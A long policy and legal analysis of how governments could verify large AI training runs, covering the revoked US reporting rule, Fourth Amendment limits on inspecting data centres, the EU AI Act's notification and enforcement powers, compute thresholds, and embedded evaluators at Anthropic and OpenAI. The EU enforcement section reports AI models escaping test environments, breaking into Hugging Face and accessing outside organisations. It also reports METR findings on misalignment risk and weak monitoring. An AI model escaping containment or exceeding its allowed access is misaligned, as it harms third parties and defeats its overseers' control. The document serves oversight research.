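Suppose a company files its report on 15 April, decides the next day to train a new model, and starts on 20 April. At 40% utilisation, the run passes 10^26 operations on 19 May. The company's next report is due on 15 July. If BIS sends questions that day, the answers are due on 14 August, almost three months after the run passed the threshold. By then the company may have released the model.

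The six-month look-ahead would have prevented many such cases. A run planned in March for August, for example, would have appeared in the April report. It would have missed sudden runs, such as when a company frees up a cluster and decides to use it at once. These will become more common as clusters grow, because a run of 10^26 operations will be a routine use of a few weeks' spare capacity. BIS could have covered them by requiring a few days' notice of unplanned runs, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for extra production.

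### Objections and revocation

BIS took public comments until 11 October 2024 and asked in particular about the reporting schedule, the thresholds, and how it should collect and store the information, which it called "extremely sensitive". Collecting less would have reduced the risk of a leak, but BIS wanted details of each company's security because it worried about theft.

The main political objection was to the legal basis. Conservative critics argued that Congress had written the Defense Production Act to secure military supplies and that Biden was stretching it to regulate software. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order because it "hinders AI innovation".

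Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 with Executive Order 14148, which the White House sent to Congress as *House Document 119-28* (2025). On 23 January he ordered agencies to review their actions under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind any that obstructed his new policy of American leadership in AI. The proposed reporting rule had never taken effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, listed it as unfinished in November 2024, and Commerce does not appear to have finalised or formally withdrawn it since.

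Trump's order on advanced models, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, relies on companies' cooperation. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that it encourages companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before public release. An earlier draft specified 90 days. The order rules out any licensing or approval requirement. It covers finished models, so a company can comply without reporting its training runs.

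### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to help the government get what the military needed from industry. Section 705 lets the president demand information from companies when necessary to administer the act. It specifically covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence, and BIS has long used it to survey industries.

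BIS tried to fit AI into that tradition. It argued that makers of aircraft, tanks and cybersecurity software already used AI, so the Pentagon needed to know which companies could supply advanced models and whether those models were reliable and safe from hackers. It also wanted to know what the models might allow an enemy to do. This is a good argument for a survey but a weaker one for permanent reporting on every large run, including runs for products unrelated to defence. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so BIS would have had to persuade a court that its reading was the best one. No court ruled on the question before Trump revoked the order.

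Under the act, someone who wilfully refuses to report faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that can afford a run of 10^26 operations, though executives would take the prison term seriously. Section 705 also bars the government from publishing confidential information that companies submit, unless the president determines that withholding it would harm national defence.

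Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it. Section 705 is not among the exceptions listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. The act lapsed from October to November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The latest extension, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026, so the section is still in force in early December. A bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* would extend the act by five years.

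Revoking Biden's order removed the instruction to collect reports but not the underlying power, so a president could order a new survey of AI companies without waiting for Congress while section 705 remains in force. A reporting system built this way can start quickly, but any later president can end it just as quickly, and it also stops if Congress doesn't renew section 705 in time.

### Inspecting a data centre under the Fourth Amendment

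Besides reports, Section 705 authorises "inspection of the books, records, and other writings, premises or property" of any person, where necessary to administer the act. BIS quoted this wording when it proposed the rule but asked only for emails and written answers. If BIS had wanted to inspect a data centre and the company had refused, the statute alone would probably not have been enough to get inspectors inside.

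The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In 1975 a federal safety inspector asked to see the working area of Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho. The firm had come up in the agency's selection process, and the inspector had no complaint against it. The owner refused because the inspector had no warrant. A federal law allowed such inspections without a warrant, but in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court sided with the owner.

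The decision limited inspectors less than it may seem to, because the Court set a much lower standard for safety inspections than for ordinary criminal searches. A criminal search warrant requires probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime at that place. For a safety inspection, an agency can get an administrative warrant by showing that it chose the business under a general plan with neutral criteria. It can also apply without telling the business, so the visit remains a surprise.

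Under a simple plan for AI, inspectors might visit every cluster above 10^20 operations per second once a year, or a few of them, chosen at random, each month. A judge could approve either plan without any suspicion of a particular company. Under Barlow's, routine inspections of declared clusters would therefore be possible, provided that Congress or an agency writes the criteria first. Section 705 contains no such criteria, and its provision for court orders covers testimony and documents but does not mention entry to buildings.

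Some industries get less protection from warrantless searches. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police had searched a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the search because junkyards were a "closely regulated" business. In such an industry, the government can inspect without a warrant if it has a substantial interest, if surprise visits are necessary, and if the law itself limits when inspectors may come and what they may examine.

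AI developers are not closely regulated in this sense, since they need no federal licence to train a model. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said it had put only four industries in this group: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels, partly because running one does not inherently pose a clear and significant risk to the public.

An AI regulator would have a better case than Los Angeles did in 2015. If Congress decided that large training runs could endanger the public and created a detailed licensing system for them, AI would look more like mining than like hotels. The industry's newness wouldn't necessarily matter, because in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a mining case, the Court remarked that it would be absurd if a new industry with enormous safety problems, such as nuclear power, could never be inspected without a warrant. But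 in 2015 the Court showed little enthusiasm for adding to the list of industries that can be inspected this way, and a law that depended on the exception would face years of litigation. Asking a judge for a warrant takes about a day and is legally much safer.

### Logs, sensors and photographs from the air

*Patel* is more relevant to demands for a cluster's records than to physical entry. Los Angeles required hotels to keep a guest register and show it to police on demand, and an owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Court struck down the rule because owners could not ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before they faced a penalty.

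A law that required developers to keep logs of their clusters and hand them over on the spot would have the same defect. The government could instead issue a subpoena, a formal demand that the company can challenge before complying. A dishonest company could alter its logs during the delay, but the Court allows officers who reasonably suspect tampering to guard the register until the hearing. A digital log is harder to guard than a book, which is another reason to record logs continuously, in a sealed copy that a judge could later order the company to open.

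Requiring notice of training runs is legally much safer than requiring logs or visits. Courts have long let agencies require regular reports from companies if the agency has the legal authority and the information is relevant to its work. In 1974, for example, the Supreme Court upheld a law that made banks report large cash transactions.

Wiring permanent government sensors to a company's racks in a data centre would very likely be a search. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court held that police had carried out a search when they attached a tracking device to a suspect's car and used it to follow him. The government would therefore need consent, a warrant or a licensing law that made the sensors a condition of operating.

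A US agency has more freedom to observe a site from outside than to enter it. After Dow Chemical refused an inspection of a plant in Michigan, the Environmental Protection Agency hired an aerial photographer, and in 1986 the Supreme Court held that this was not a search. In 2001 the Court required a warrant for thermal imaging of a private home, but it based that ruling on the special privacy of the home. An agency could therefore photograph a data centre from the air without a warrant, and could probably also measure its heat, which would help it find undeclared clusters.

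### When the developer is a tenant

Many developers train on chips in somebody else's building. The owner can let inspectors into areas it controls, such as the power supply and cooling plant, but it generally can't consent to a search of a tenant's space. In *Chapman v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court rejected a police search of a rented house that only the landlord had allowed. Similarly, if a developer keeps its own servers in a locked cage at a shared data centre, inspectors would need the developer's consent or a warrant that covered the cage.

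In cloud computing, the provider owns the machines and customers use them remotely, so the provider can show inspectors its own chips. It also has business records of how many chips each customer used and for how long. The Supreme Court has traditionally held that customers have no Fourth Amendment claim over records that a company keeps about them. In 2018 it narrowed that principle for mobile-phone location data, which can reveal a person's whole daily life. Records of a developer's chip rentals seem much closer to the bank records in the older cases.

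The provider can still object on its own behalf, as the hotel owners did in Los Angeles. If it cooperates or loses in court, an inspector can use the provider's records to estimate the most compute the developer could have used for training, without seeing the model.

The Stored Communications Act generally prevents cloud companies from giving the government their customers' files without a warrant or other legal process. An inspector who wanted to read the training code or copy the model's weights would therefore have to go to the developer or to a judge. This is convenient for verification because the records that are easiest to get from a cloud company are also the least sensitive. Developers that own their data centres have no outside provider keeping such records, so an inspector would have to rely more on the electricity company and the chip supplier.

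### Who pays for a leaked secret

A warrant allows inspectors to enter the building but doesn't determine what the government may do with what they learn. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this requirement can apply to trade secrets.

Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data in order to sell its pesticides. The agency could use the data when it considered competitors' products, and could disclose some of it. Using or disclosing data submitted between 1972 and 1978 could be a taking, because the law then guaranteed that trade secrets would be kept confidential. Monsanto had no claim for data submitted after 1978, because Congress had changed the law and the company knew the conditions when it applied.

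Section 705 promises confidentiality for the reports that companies sent to Commerce in 2024, so they resemble Monsanto's data from the protected years. If the government published them, or passed them to a foreign government under a treaty, the companies could ask for compensation. The sum might be small for a report on planned runs, but it could reach billions of dollars if inspectors leaked a leading model's weights.

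A future law could reduce this risk by stating in advance who will see the information. That worked in *Monsanto* partly because the company received a valuable benefit in return, permission to sell a hazardous product. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat the right to sell raisins as a similar government benefit. Training a model currently requires no permission, so an AI developer could argue that it gets nothing in exchange for its secrets. Requiring a licence for large runs would weaken that argument and help bring AI into the group of closely regulated industries. The constitutional case for inspections is therefore strongest under the kind of licensing system that Trump's 2026 order rules out.

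The government is unlikely to owe compensation for the visit itself. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by giving union organisers a right to enter farms, but added that ordinary health and safety inspections are generally not takings.

### Warrants for foreign inspectors

A treaty can't remove these limits. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), four of the six justices in the majority wrote that no agreement with a foreign country can free the government from the Constitution. Congress therefore had to reconcile the Chemical Weapons Convention with the Fourth Amendment, which it did in a 1998 implementation act.

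Under that act, the government first asks the owner or operator for consent, which the company may refuse for any reason or none. If it refuses a routine inspection, the government applies to a federal magistrate judge for an administrative warrant and explains how the inspectors chose the site. For a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. A 2006 law on IAEA inspections in the US also starts with consent and provides for administrative warrants if consent is refused.

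The 1998 act also lets companies sue the US government for losses from leaks, since they can't recover those losses from the OPCW. An AI treaty would need a similar arrangement.

Other parts of the act are harder to defend. It lets the president refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, although the treaty gives no member a right to refuse a challenge inspection. It also bars samples collected in the US from leaving the country for analysis. These provisions protect American secrets, but they give other governments an excuse to demand similar exemptions. If the US reserved the right to keep Chinese inspectors out of a data centre on national security grounds, China would surely do the same, and almost any leading AI cluster could be exempted on those grounds.

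Routine inspections of AI clusters would fit the 1998 model well. The US government could show a judge the register of clusters and the random draw that selected the site. A challenge inspection would be harder, because probable cause requires a suspected crime. Congress would first have to make it a crime to hide a large cluster or carry out an undeclared training run, as it did with chemical weapons. The accusing government would then have to share enough evidence to convince an American judge.

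Evidence that a building draws 100 megawatts, gives off matching heat and appears on no register might be enough for a judge to grant a warrant to inspect it as a suspected hidden cluster. It would be much harder to get a warrant for a declared cluster suspected of an undeclared training run, since its power use and heat would not distinguish training from inference.

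## The EU AI Act: notice to the Commission and its powers to investigate

The European Union has a notification duty like the one the US dropped in January 2025. Its AI Act, adopted in June 2024, requires companies to tell the European Commission, the EU's executive, when they train a model above a compute threshold. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. The Commission's AI Office oversees compliance, mostly by reading documents and testing models remotely.

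### Who has to notify

The Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. A provider is a company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market. Every provider must keep technical documentation that includes the training compute and the training time. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test the models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control among the dangers.

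Under Article 51, a model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists, so the law presumes them for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the US threshold. A provider can argue in its notice that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and under its guidance, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

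The threshold applies to cumulative compute, which includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. A developer therefore can't stay below it by splitting the training of one model into several runs, as the proposed US rule might have allowed.

### From planned run to notice

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the requirement or "it becomes known that it will be met". The Commission's 2025 guidelines expect providers to estimate total training compute before they start the large pre-training run. They can base the estimate on the planned model size and amount of data (6ND) or on the planned hardware and running time.

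Suppose a company plans a model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2×10^11) × (2×10^13) = 2.4×10^25 FLOP

The 100,000-chip cluster from earlier sections performs 4×10^19 FLOP per second, so the run takes about a week. The company settles the design and reserves the chips on 1 March 2027. It starts training on 22 March, passes 10^25 FLOP on 25 March and finishes on 29 March. The deadline for notifying the Commission depends on when the company knew that the run would pass 10^25 FLOP.

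| Event that starts the two weeks | Date | Notice due | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company commits the chips | 1 March | About 15 March | A week before the run starts |
| The run starts | 22 March | About 5 April | A week after it ends |
| The run passes the threshold | 25 March | About 8 April | Ten days after it ends |

A company that follows the guidelines can't honestly choose the last date, because its own estimate will already have shown that the run would pass the threshold. The choice between the first two dates is less clear, since Article 52 doesn't define "known" and the guidelines don't bind the courts. Erben and colleagues favour the earlier date, when the developer commits the chips, and would add a fuller notice after training and another when the model is final. The first notice would give the number and type of chips, their expected utilisation, the planned duration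 of the run and the basic design of the model.

Even the earliest notice doesn't delay the training run, because the Act has no waiting period and the company needs no approval to start. The company also doesn't have to declare its clusters, so the Commission has no basis for compute accounting.

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, one way to show they comply with the Act, give slightly more warning. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that their reports must describe how they intend to develop a model further over the next six months. This resembles the six-month look-ahead in the US proposal, but concerns a model the company has already reported.

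### Questions, tests, orders and fines

The Commission's powers over these models get stronger in four steps.

1. **Requests for information.** Article 91 lets the Commission ask a provider for its documentation and, according to SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), for anything else it needs to assess compliance.
2. **Evaluation.** Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can test a model if the provider's answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. It can ask for access through a programming interface or to the source code, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing.
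3. **Corrective measures.** Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding.
4. **Fines.** Under Article 101, the maximum is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million.

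The Commission can fine a provider for refusing a request or blocking an evaluation, even if it never proves that the model broke any other rule. The IAEA, by contrast, has no power to fine a state that refuses its inspectors.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out procedural rules for evaluations. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, the means to inspect and change the system while it runs, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider may not impose technical limits that would seriously hamper the evaluation. In terms of the table in the first section, this access gives evaluators a very good view of the model, but they may learn much less about the training run that produced it.

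The procedural rules also let the Commission take urgent interim measures, including blocking a model's release, before formal proceedings begin. It needs only preliminary evidence of a violation and a risk of serious damage. Article 93 and these interim measures allow the Commission to restrict models from the European market, although Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by the regulatory news service MLex (2026), argued that the AI Office cannot do so and that fines are its strongest power. He also argued, more convincingly, that a restriction might achieve little if the model remains available on the internet.

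### Can officials enter the building?

The Commission almost certainly cannot enter premises to inspect a training run. Articles 91 to 93 contain no right to enter an office or a data centre. *Section 5*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the relevant headings, lists powers to request information, evaluate models and request measures, but no power to inspect premises.

The omission matters because EU lawmakers normally state such a power explicitly. Competition law lets the Commission search companies' offices in surprise "dawn raids", and the Digital Services Act lets it inspect the premises of very large online platforms. In *Hoechst v Commission* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that public authorities need a legal basis to intervene in a company's private affairs, so the Commission could hardly infer a right of entry from a law that doesn't mention one.

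The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, did not change Article 92, which still gives the Commission no power to visit data centres. The new procedural rules mention "access to the infrastructure used for hosting" a model, but this is a weak basis for such visits. The phrase appears in a list of technical ways to examine a model, and procedural rules can't create a power that the Act lacks. The infrastructure that hosts a finished model may also be on a different continent from the cluster that trained it.

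Article 75 of the original Act offered another possible route to inspection. It gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over products, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model. Under a 2019 EU regulation, those authorities can make unannounced inspections and enter business premises. The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus would have rewritten Article 75 and left the exact powers to later rules, so it is less certain what officials may do now. In any case, the power to check products on the market would be hard to stretch into an audit of a training run.

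### Protecting secrets from both sides

Article 78 requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, including source code. It may request only the data it strictly needs, must keep that data secure, and must delete it when the work is done. Outside experts have the same duties. Before appointing one, the Commission checks the expert's security arrangements and any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object that an expert isn't independent. EU law also makes the Union liable for damage its institutions cause, so a company harmed by a leak could sue the Union, whereas it couldn't sue the OPCW.

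The procedural rules also protect the evaluators' secrets. The Commission can require a provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, whereas in a chemical inspection the host watches the inspectors. The Commission has a good reason for this, because a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to pass them. But companies also use access logs to detect theft. Switching the logs off carries little risk while evaluators are only testing a chatbot, but if they can copy the model's weights, the company loses one of its main protections when it most needs it. A log kept sealed by a neutral third party would be a better compromise.

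### Providers and data centres abroad

The Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU. The representative can receive letters and hand over documents, but is unlikely to have access to a computing cluster outside the EU.

Adding a right of entry to the Act would do little to solve this, because European officials can't search a data centre in the US or China without that country's consent. Remote access to a model works across borders, which is the main practical advantage of the EU's approach, but it still requires the company's cooperation. The Next Web reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026. At that time the company could refuse without penalty.

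A company can also avoid the Act by staying out of the EU market. The law firm Weil advises American providers that want to remain outside the Act's scope to exclude use in the EU in their contracts. A developer willing to give up European customers could therefore train a model of any size without telling the Commission. Most commercial developers would lose too much business by doing this, but a military laboratory would lose none.

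The US government may also resist on its companies' behalf. After the Commission fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July 2026, President Trump threatened the EU with substantial tariffs, according to The Next Web. A large fine on an American AI company could prompt a similar threat.

### The first four months of enforcement

Two incidents gave the AI Office its first big case. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported on 31 July that the Commission was already talking to both companies, two days before its enforcement powers began.

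On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

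OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

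Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson saying, more cautiously, that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The case had therefore reached the first of the four steps after four months.

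The later steps will also take time. If the Commission reaches preliminary findings against a provider, the provider has at least 21 days to respond. The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after a violation, or up to ten if its investigation keeps restarting the limitation period. These timelines are normal for a European investigation of a large company, but they are much longer than the one-week training run in the example above.

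Staffing may limit the AI Office's investigations more than the law does. In 2026 about 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. They can get help from the EU's cybersecurity agency and from a panel of independent scientists. The scientists have signed confidentiality declarations and can alert the office to systemic risks. The European Commission reports that the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October.

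The notification duty has so far played no visible part in this. The AI Office learned of the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI reported it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, warns that companies may not have to report future incidents of this kind.

### Models that stay inside the company

The two companies' best defence is that the Act doesn't cover the incidents, because both happened during tests and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that, by OpenAI's own account, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident.

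The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that attacks a real company's servers is operating outside the laboratory. But the Act defines real-world testing as something a developer does on purpose to gather data about a system, and nobody planned these attacks. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, told MLex that the Act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" whenever an experimental agent escapes. That is a persuasive argument about what the law ought to cover, but a court may still hold the Commission to the Act's definition of real-world testing.

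The more important question for verification is whether a company must notify the Commission of a model it trains but never sells. Weil says the Act generally doesn't apply to a model used only inside the company, provided that it isn't essential to a product or service and doesn't affect individuals' rights. This follows a recital, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, so the largest internal models would still be covered. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but can't override them.

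Pistillo reads the articles together to mean that the Act would apply from internal deployment, when a company makes a finished model available to its own staff, though he calls the question open. Research and testing before that point would be exempt, as would a model developed and used solely for scientific research. This reading has a practical weakness because the Act's phrase for putting a system into service covers a company's own use "in the Union". A developer whose engineers all work in San Francisco could argue that its own use takes place outside the EU.

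The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act would need an update if the exemption turned out to be as broad as the companies hope.

If a company later sells a model, its duties as provider reach back to when the model was still secret, because the Commission treats a model's life as beginning with the large pre-training run, as Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains. The gap concerns models that a company keeps for itself. GPT-4 spent six months inside OpenAI before its release, and a company that uses its best model mainly to develop the next one might never release it. Such a model could be the most capable in the world,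 and its developer could plausibly claim that it did not have to notify the Commission. A notification rule for verification should therefore depend on the training run, regardless of whether the developer plans to sell the model.

### A threshold from 2023

EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, when only a handful of models had passed it. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (April 2026) reported that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. Experts and some EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

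Whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold depends on what the threshold is for. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, used about 2×10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold of 10^25. The largest known run in 2026 used about 5×10^26 FLOP. If the Commission wants to follow the leading developers, it should therefore raise the threshold 25-fold, to 2.5×10^26 FLOP, which is again half the largest run.

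If the Commission wants to cover every model as capable as those of 2023, it should lower the 10^25 FLOP threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research which found that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. That is four doublings in three years, so a developer could now match a 10^25 FLOP model from 2023 with about 6×10^23 FLOP. A single threshold cannot serve both aims, because they require values that differ by a factor of 400.

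Developers have also shifted some of their compute to training after the pre-training stage. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model this way, mostly to improve its reasoning. The Act handles this shift well because it counts compute from all stages of training, though not from inference. Frequent updates are harder to handle because, if a company improves its model every week, someone has to decide when it has become a new model that requires a new notice.

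Erben and colleagues would raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, arguing that the current one catches older models that probably pose no systemic risk. A higher threshold would also suit the AI Office, which can't evaluate many models in depth with 40 safety staff. They suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year.

Their second option is a threshold that moves, for example a tenth of the largest known training run, which would be 5×10^25 today. This would keep pace with the industry without a new political decision each time. However, developers often keep the size of their runs secret, so the legal duty would depend on an outside estimate. A competitor's announcement could also shift the threshold during a run, so that a company that started below it ends up above it, or the reverse. Regulators could instead use tests of ability, which track danger more directly, but they would lose early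 notice.

The case for keeping the threshold at 10^25 is that giving notice is a small burden on companies, and a low threshold lets the Commission see more of what developers are doing, including efficient models that a higher threshold would miss. A stable threshold also helps companies plan. The Commission can already exempt a model that exceeds the threshold but poses no systemic risk.

Most of this disagreement arises because the same threshold, 10^25 FLOP, triggers both the notice, which costs little to file, and the duties to test and secure the model, which are expensive. The EU could keep 10^25 for notices and raise the threshold for the other duties to 10^26 or more, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention separates declaration from inspection. The Commission can change the existing threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states object, but splitting it in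 two would probably require an amendment to the Act.

### Checking the declared figure

Whatever the threshold, the Commission has to decide whether to believe the number in a notice. Erben and colleagues recommend that every provider report both the hardware estimate and the 6ND estimate. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published their study, but they are outside experts and don't speak for the Centre.

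They would also compare each model's performance with its declared compute and investigate any model that performs far better than others trained with the same amount. This needs no access to the company, but it would produce false alarms. If algorithms have become 16 times more efficient in three years, an honest developer with a new method will look much like a dishonest one that used 16 times the declared compute. The comparison is therefore useful for deciding whom to question, but it is weak proof of a false declaration.

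Cloud companies' usage records would be better evidence, but Erben and colleagues doubt that the Act gives the Commission authority to collect them. Article 91 lets the Commission question model providers, which don't include companies that only rent out chips. Technical checks on the chips could provide the missing evidence, but the Act doesn't require anyone to install them.

Undeclared runs are harder to find. The study suggests making cloud companies identify their largest customers (as banks must), keeping a database of large clusters and their owners, and protecting whistleblowers. Mätzler reports that the Commission's AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, which may be its best chance of learning about a secret run, since a large run involves many employees and some of them will know the law. The first two suggestions would need new EU legislation and cooperation from the countries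 where the clusters are. Erben and colleagues conclude that comprehensive verification is probably not feasible without additional laws or international agreements.

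## Evaluators inside US AI companies, and the bills to require them

Evaluators from private organisations have been working inside American AI companies since autumn 2026, testing models, reading internal documents and questioning staff. No federal law requires the companies to let them in. These evaluators are the closest thing AI has to resident inspectors, who work permanently at the site they oversee. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. Three proposals in Congress would make some form of outside evaluation of AI compulsory.

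### Six METR staff at Anthropic

METR is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests the most advanced AI models. It used to work from outside the AI companies, and it wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim it had audited anything. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, Anthropic supplied internal documents, answered written questions and made key employees available for interviews. METR therefore depended heavily on what Anthropic chose to share.

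Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment and workspace. They can use internal tools and systems on almost the same terms as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* ("Anthropic gives six METR evaluators employee-like access") (2026).

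Anthropic likened the team to the government examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is fair for what METR can see, but a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. METR is at Anthropic by agreement, and no law would stop the company from ending the arrangement after an unwelcome report.

Boero (2026) points out in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR decides what to publish and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require redactions, but METR may then tell readers that it has removed something and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. Chemical weapons inspectors have a similar right to record in their report that the host refused a question.

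Anthropic gives two reasons for withholding information: some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". The second category covers much of what a company would have to put in a notice of a training run.

The company also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. These evaluators get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators in general could watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and talk directly to the people involved.

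Someone with that access might learn of a planned training run weeks before it starts, and no US regulator has a right to such notice. They could also learn which runs a company had cancelled, split or renamed. But METR's job so far has been to assess risks, and nobody has asked it to confirm that Anthropic has listed all its large runs. METR's staff work in an office, so they would know Anthropic's clusters mainly from the company's own records.

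### Four organisations at OpenAI

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication.

Anthropic has given one team broad access, while OpenAI has divided the work among four teams. OpenAI's approach exposes fewer secrets to each organisation and brings in more kinds of expertise. But a problem may fall outside every agreed scope and go unnoticed, because each team sees only its own part. The right to ask for a delay could also matter a good deal, because a warning about a model is much less useful after its release.

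METR now works inside two direct competitors, so it can compare their practices. But its staff could also carelessly reveal one company's valuable methods to the other, which gives both companies a reason to keep the evaluation teams apart.

### What METR found

Anthropic published a report in August 2026 on the risks from its models, and METR reviewed it in parts. In October METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low as of July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

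METR published two more documents on 5 November, both about the use of AI to speed up AI research. If models take over much of the work of building their successors, abilities could grow faster than anyone can test them. Anthropic's safety policy therefore includes an early-warning threshold for such acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed this threshold.

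The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated the speed of progress. Most of the METR staff who worked on it judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

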